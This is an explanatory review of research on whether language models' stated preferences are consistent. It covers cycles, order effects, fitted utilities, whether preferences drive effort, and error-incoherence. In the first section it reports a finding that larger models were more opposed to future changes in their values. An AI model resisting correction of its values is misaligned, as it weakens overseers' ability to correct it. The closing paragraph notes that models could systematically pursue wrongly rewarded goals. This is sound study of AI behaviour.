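Researchers can look for a trend towards consistency by comparing language models of different sizes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 23 models chose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The more capable the model, the less often its choices among three outcomes formed a cycle, and the rate was below 1 per cent in the largest. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three.

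A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and the values they assigned to gambles were closer to the average value of the possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values. These results suggest that something about training larger models makes their stated preferences more consistent, though they don't show that any model corrected its own inconsistencies.

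Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Combining answers can create a consistent ranking that the model never followed, as these invented figures show:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of questions | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Second set of questions | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, but the average ranks A first, B second and C third.

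*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real data. The study asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered twelve sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders. A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but models followed their ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in only 8. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking.

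Reversing the order of the two options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as almost the least bad in the other. But Wasson and colleagues didn't let the models reason before answering, and Tak and colleagues had found that reasoning makes models' choices more consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random noise could explain such conflicts. They had seven models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. There were significant inconsistencies in every model and task, even with the wording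 and order held fixed. Assuming that a model switches between several rankings often predicted its choices better than assuming it has only one.

Their general test is stricter than the method it is meant to challenge because it assumes that all outcomes are equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes' values to be noisier than others. Uneven noise can make someone choose A over C less reliably than B over C, even if they rank A above B. But it can't produce a majority cycle like the one with the athlete, so that cycle is stronger evidence against a single ranking.

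Language models also give inconsistent answers when the form of a question changes, as people do when they choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate what a described person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. If the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost the same, the second should have to become $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. When asked directly how much cheaper an option would have to be, the models often gave answers that differed substantially from the amount their first estimates implied. The test assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the person.

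Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of scale will make language models fully consistent, because they choose likely words rather than valuable actions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 40 per cent chance when asked whether A is true, 40 per cent for B, and 80 per cent for "A or B". If it always picks the likelier word, it will answer "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B". Goldstein extends this reasoning to choices and concludes that a model's choices must contain cycles. But he assumes that the model is uncertain what to answer, and accepts that it may avoid conflicts within one conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. His argument is therefore compatible with a model whose choices very rarely conflict.

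### From stated preferences to behaviour

Even very consistent choices between outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund something that the model had ranked either high or low.

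Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since when they wrote a version after a direct appeal for effort, judges preferred it 76.8 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing, so these preferences might still matter when a model chooses between actions. But a model can apparently rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

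### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. They then defined

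error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes are entirely random. It can rise while the model improves. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 10 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

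On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, models' error-incoherence rose the longer they reasoned or acted. It also rose when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same question. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in most cases, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the rise. Within one family of models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The models dated from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

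This measure doesn't test whether a model satisfies the axioms. A model with cyclic preferences would have no variance if it made the same choices every time. A model with a perfectly consistent goal could still score high if it made random mistakes in pursuing that goal. Averaging several attempts reduces such mistakes, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models get better at doing what their training rewarded.
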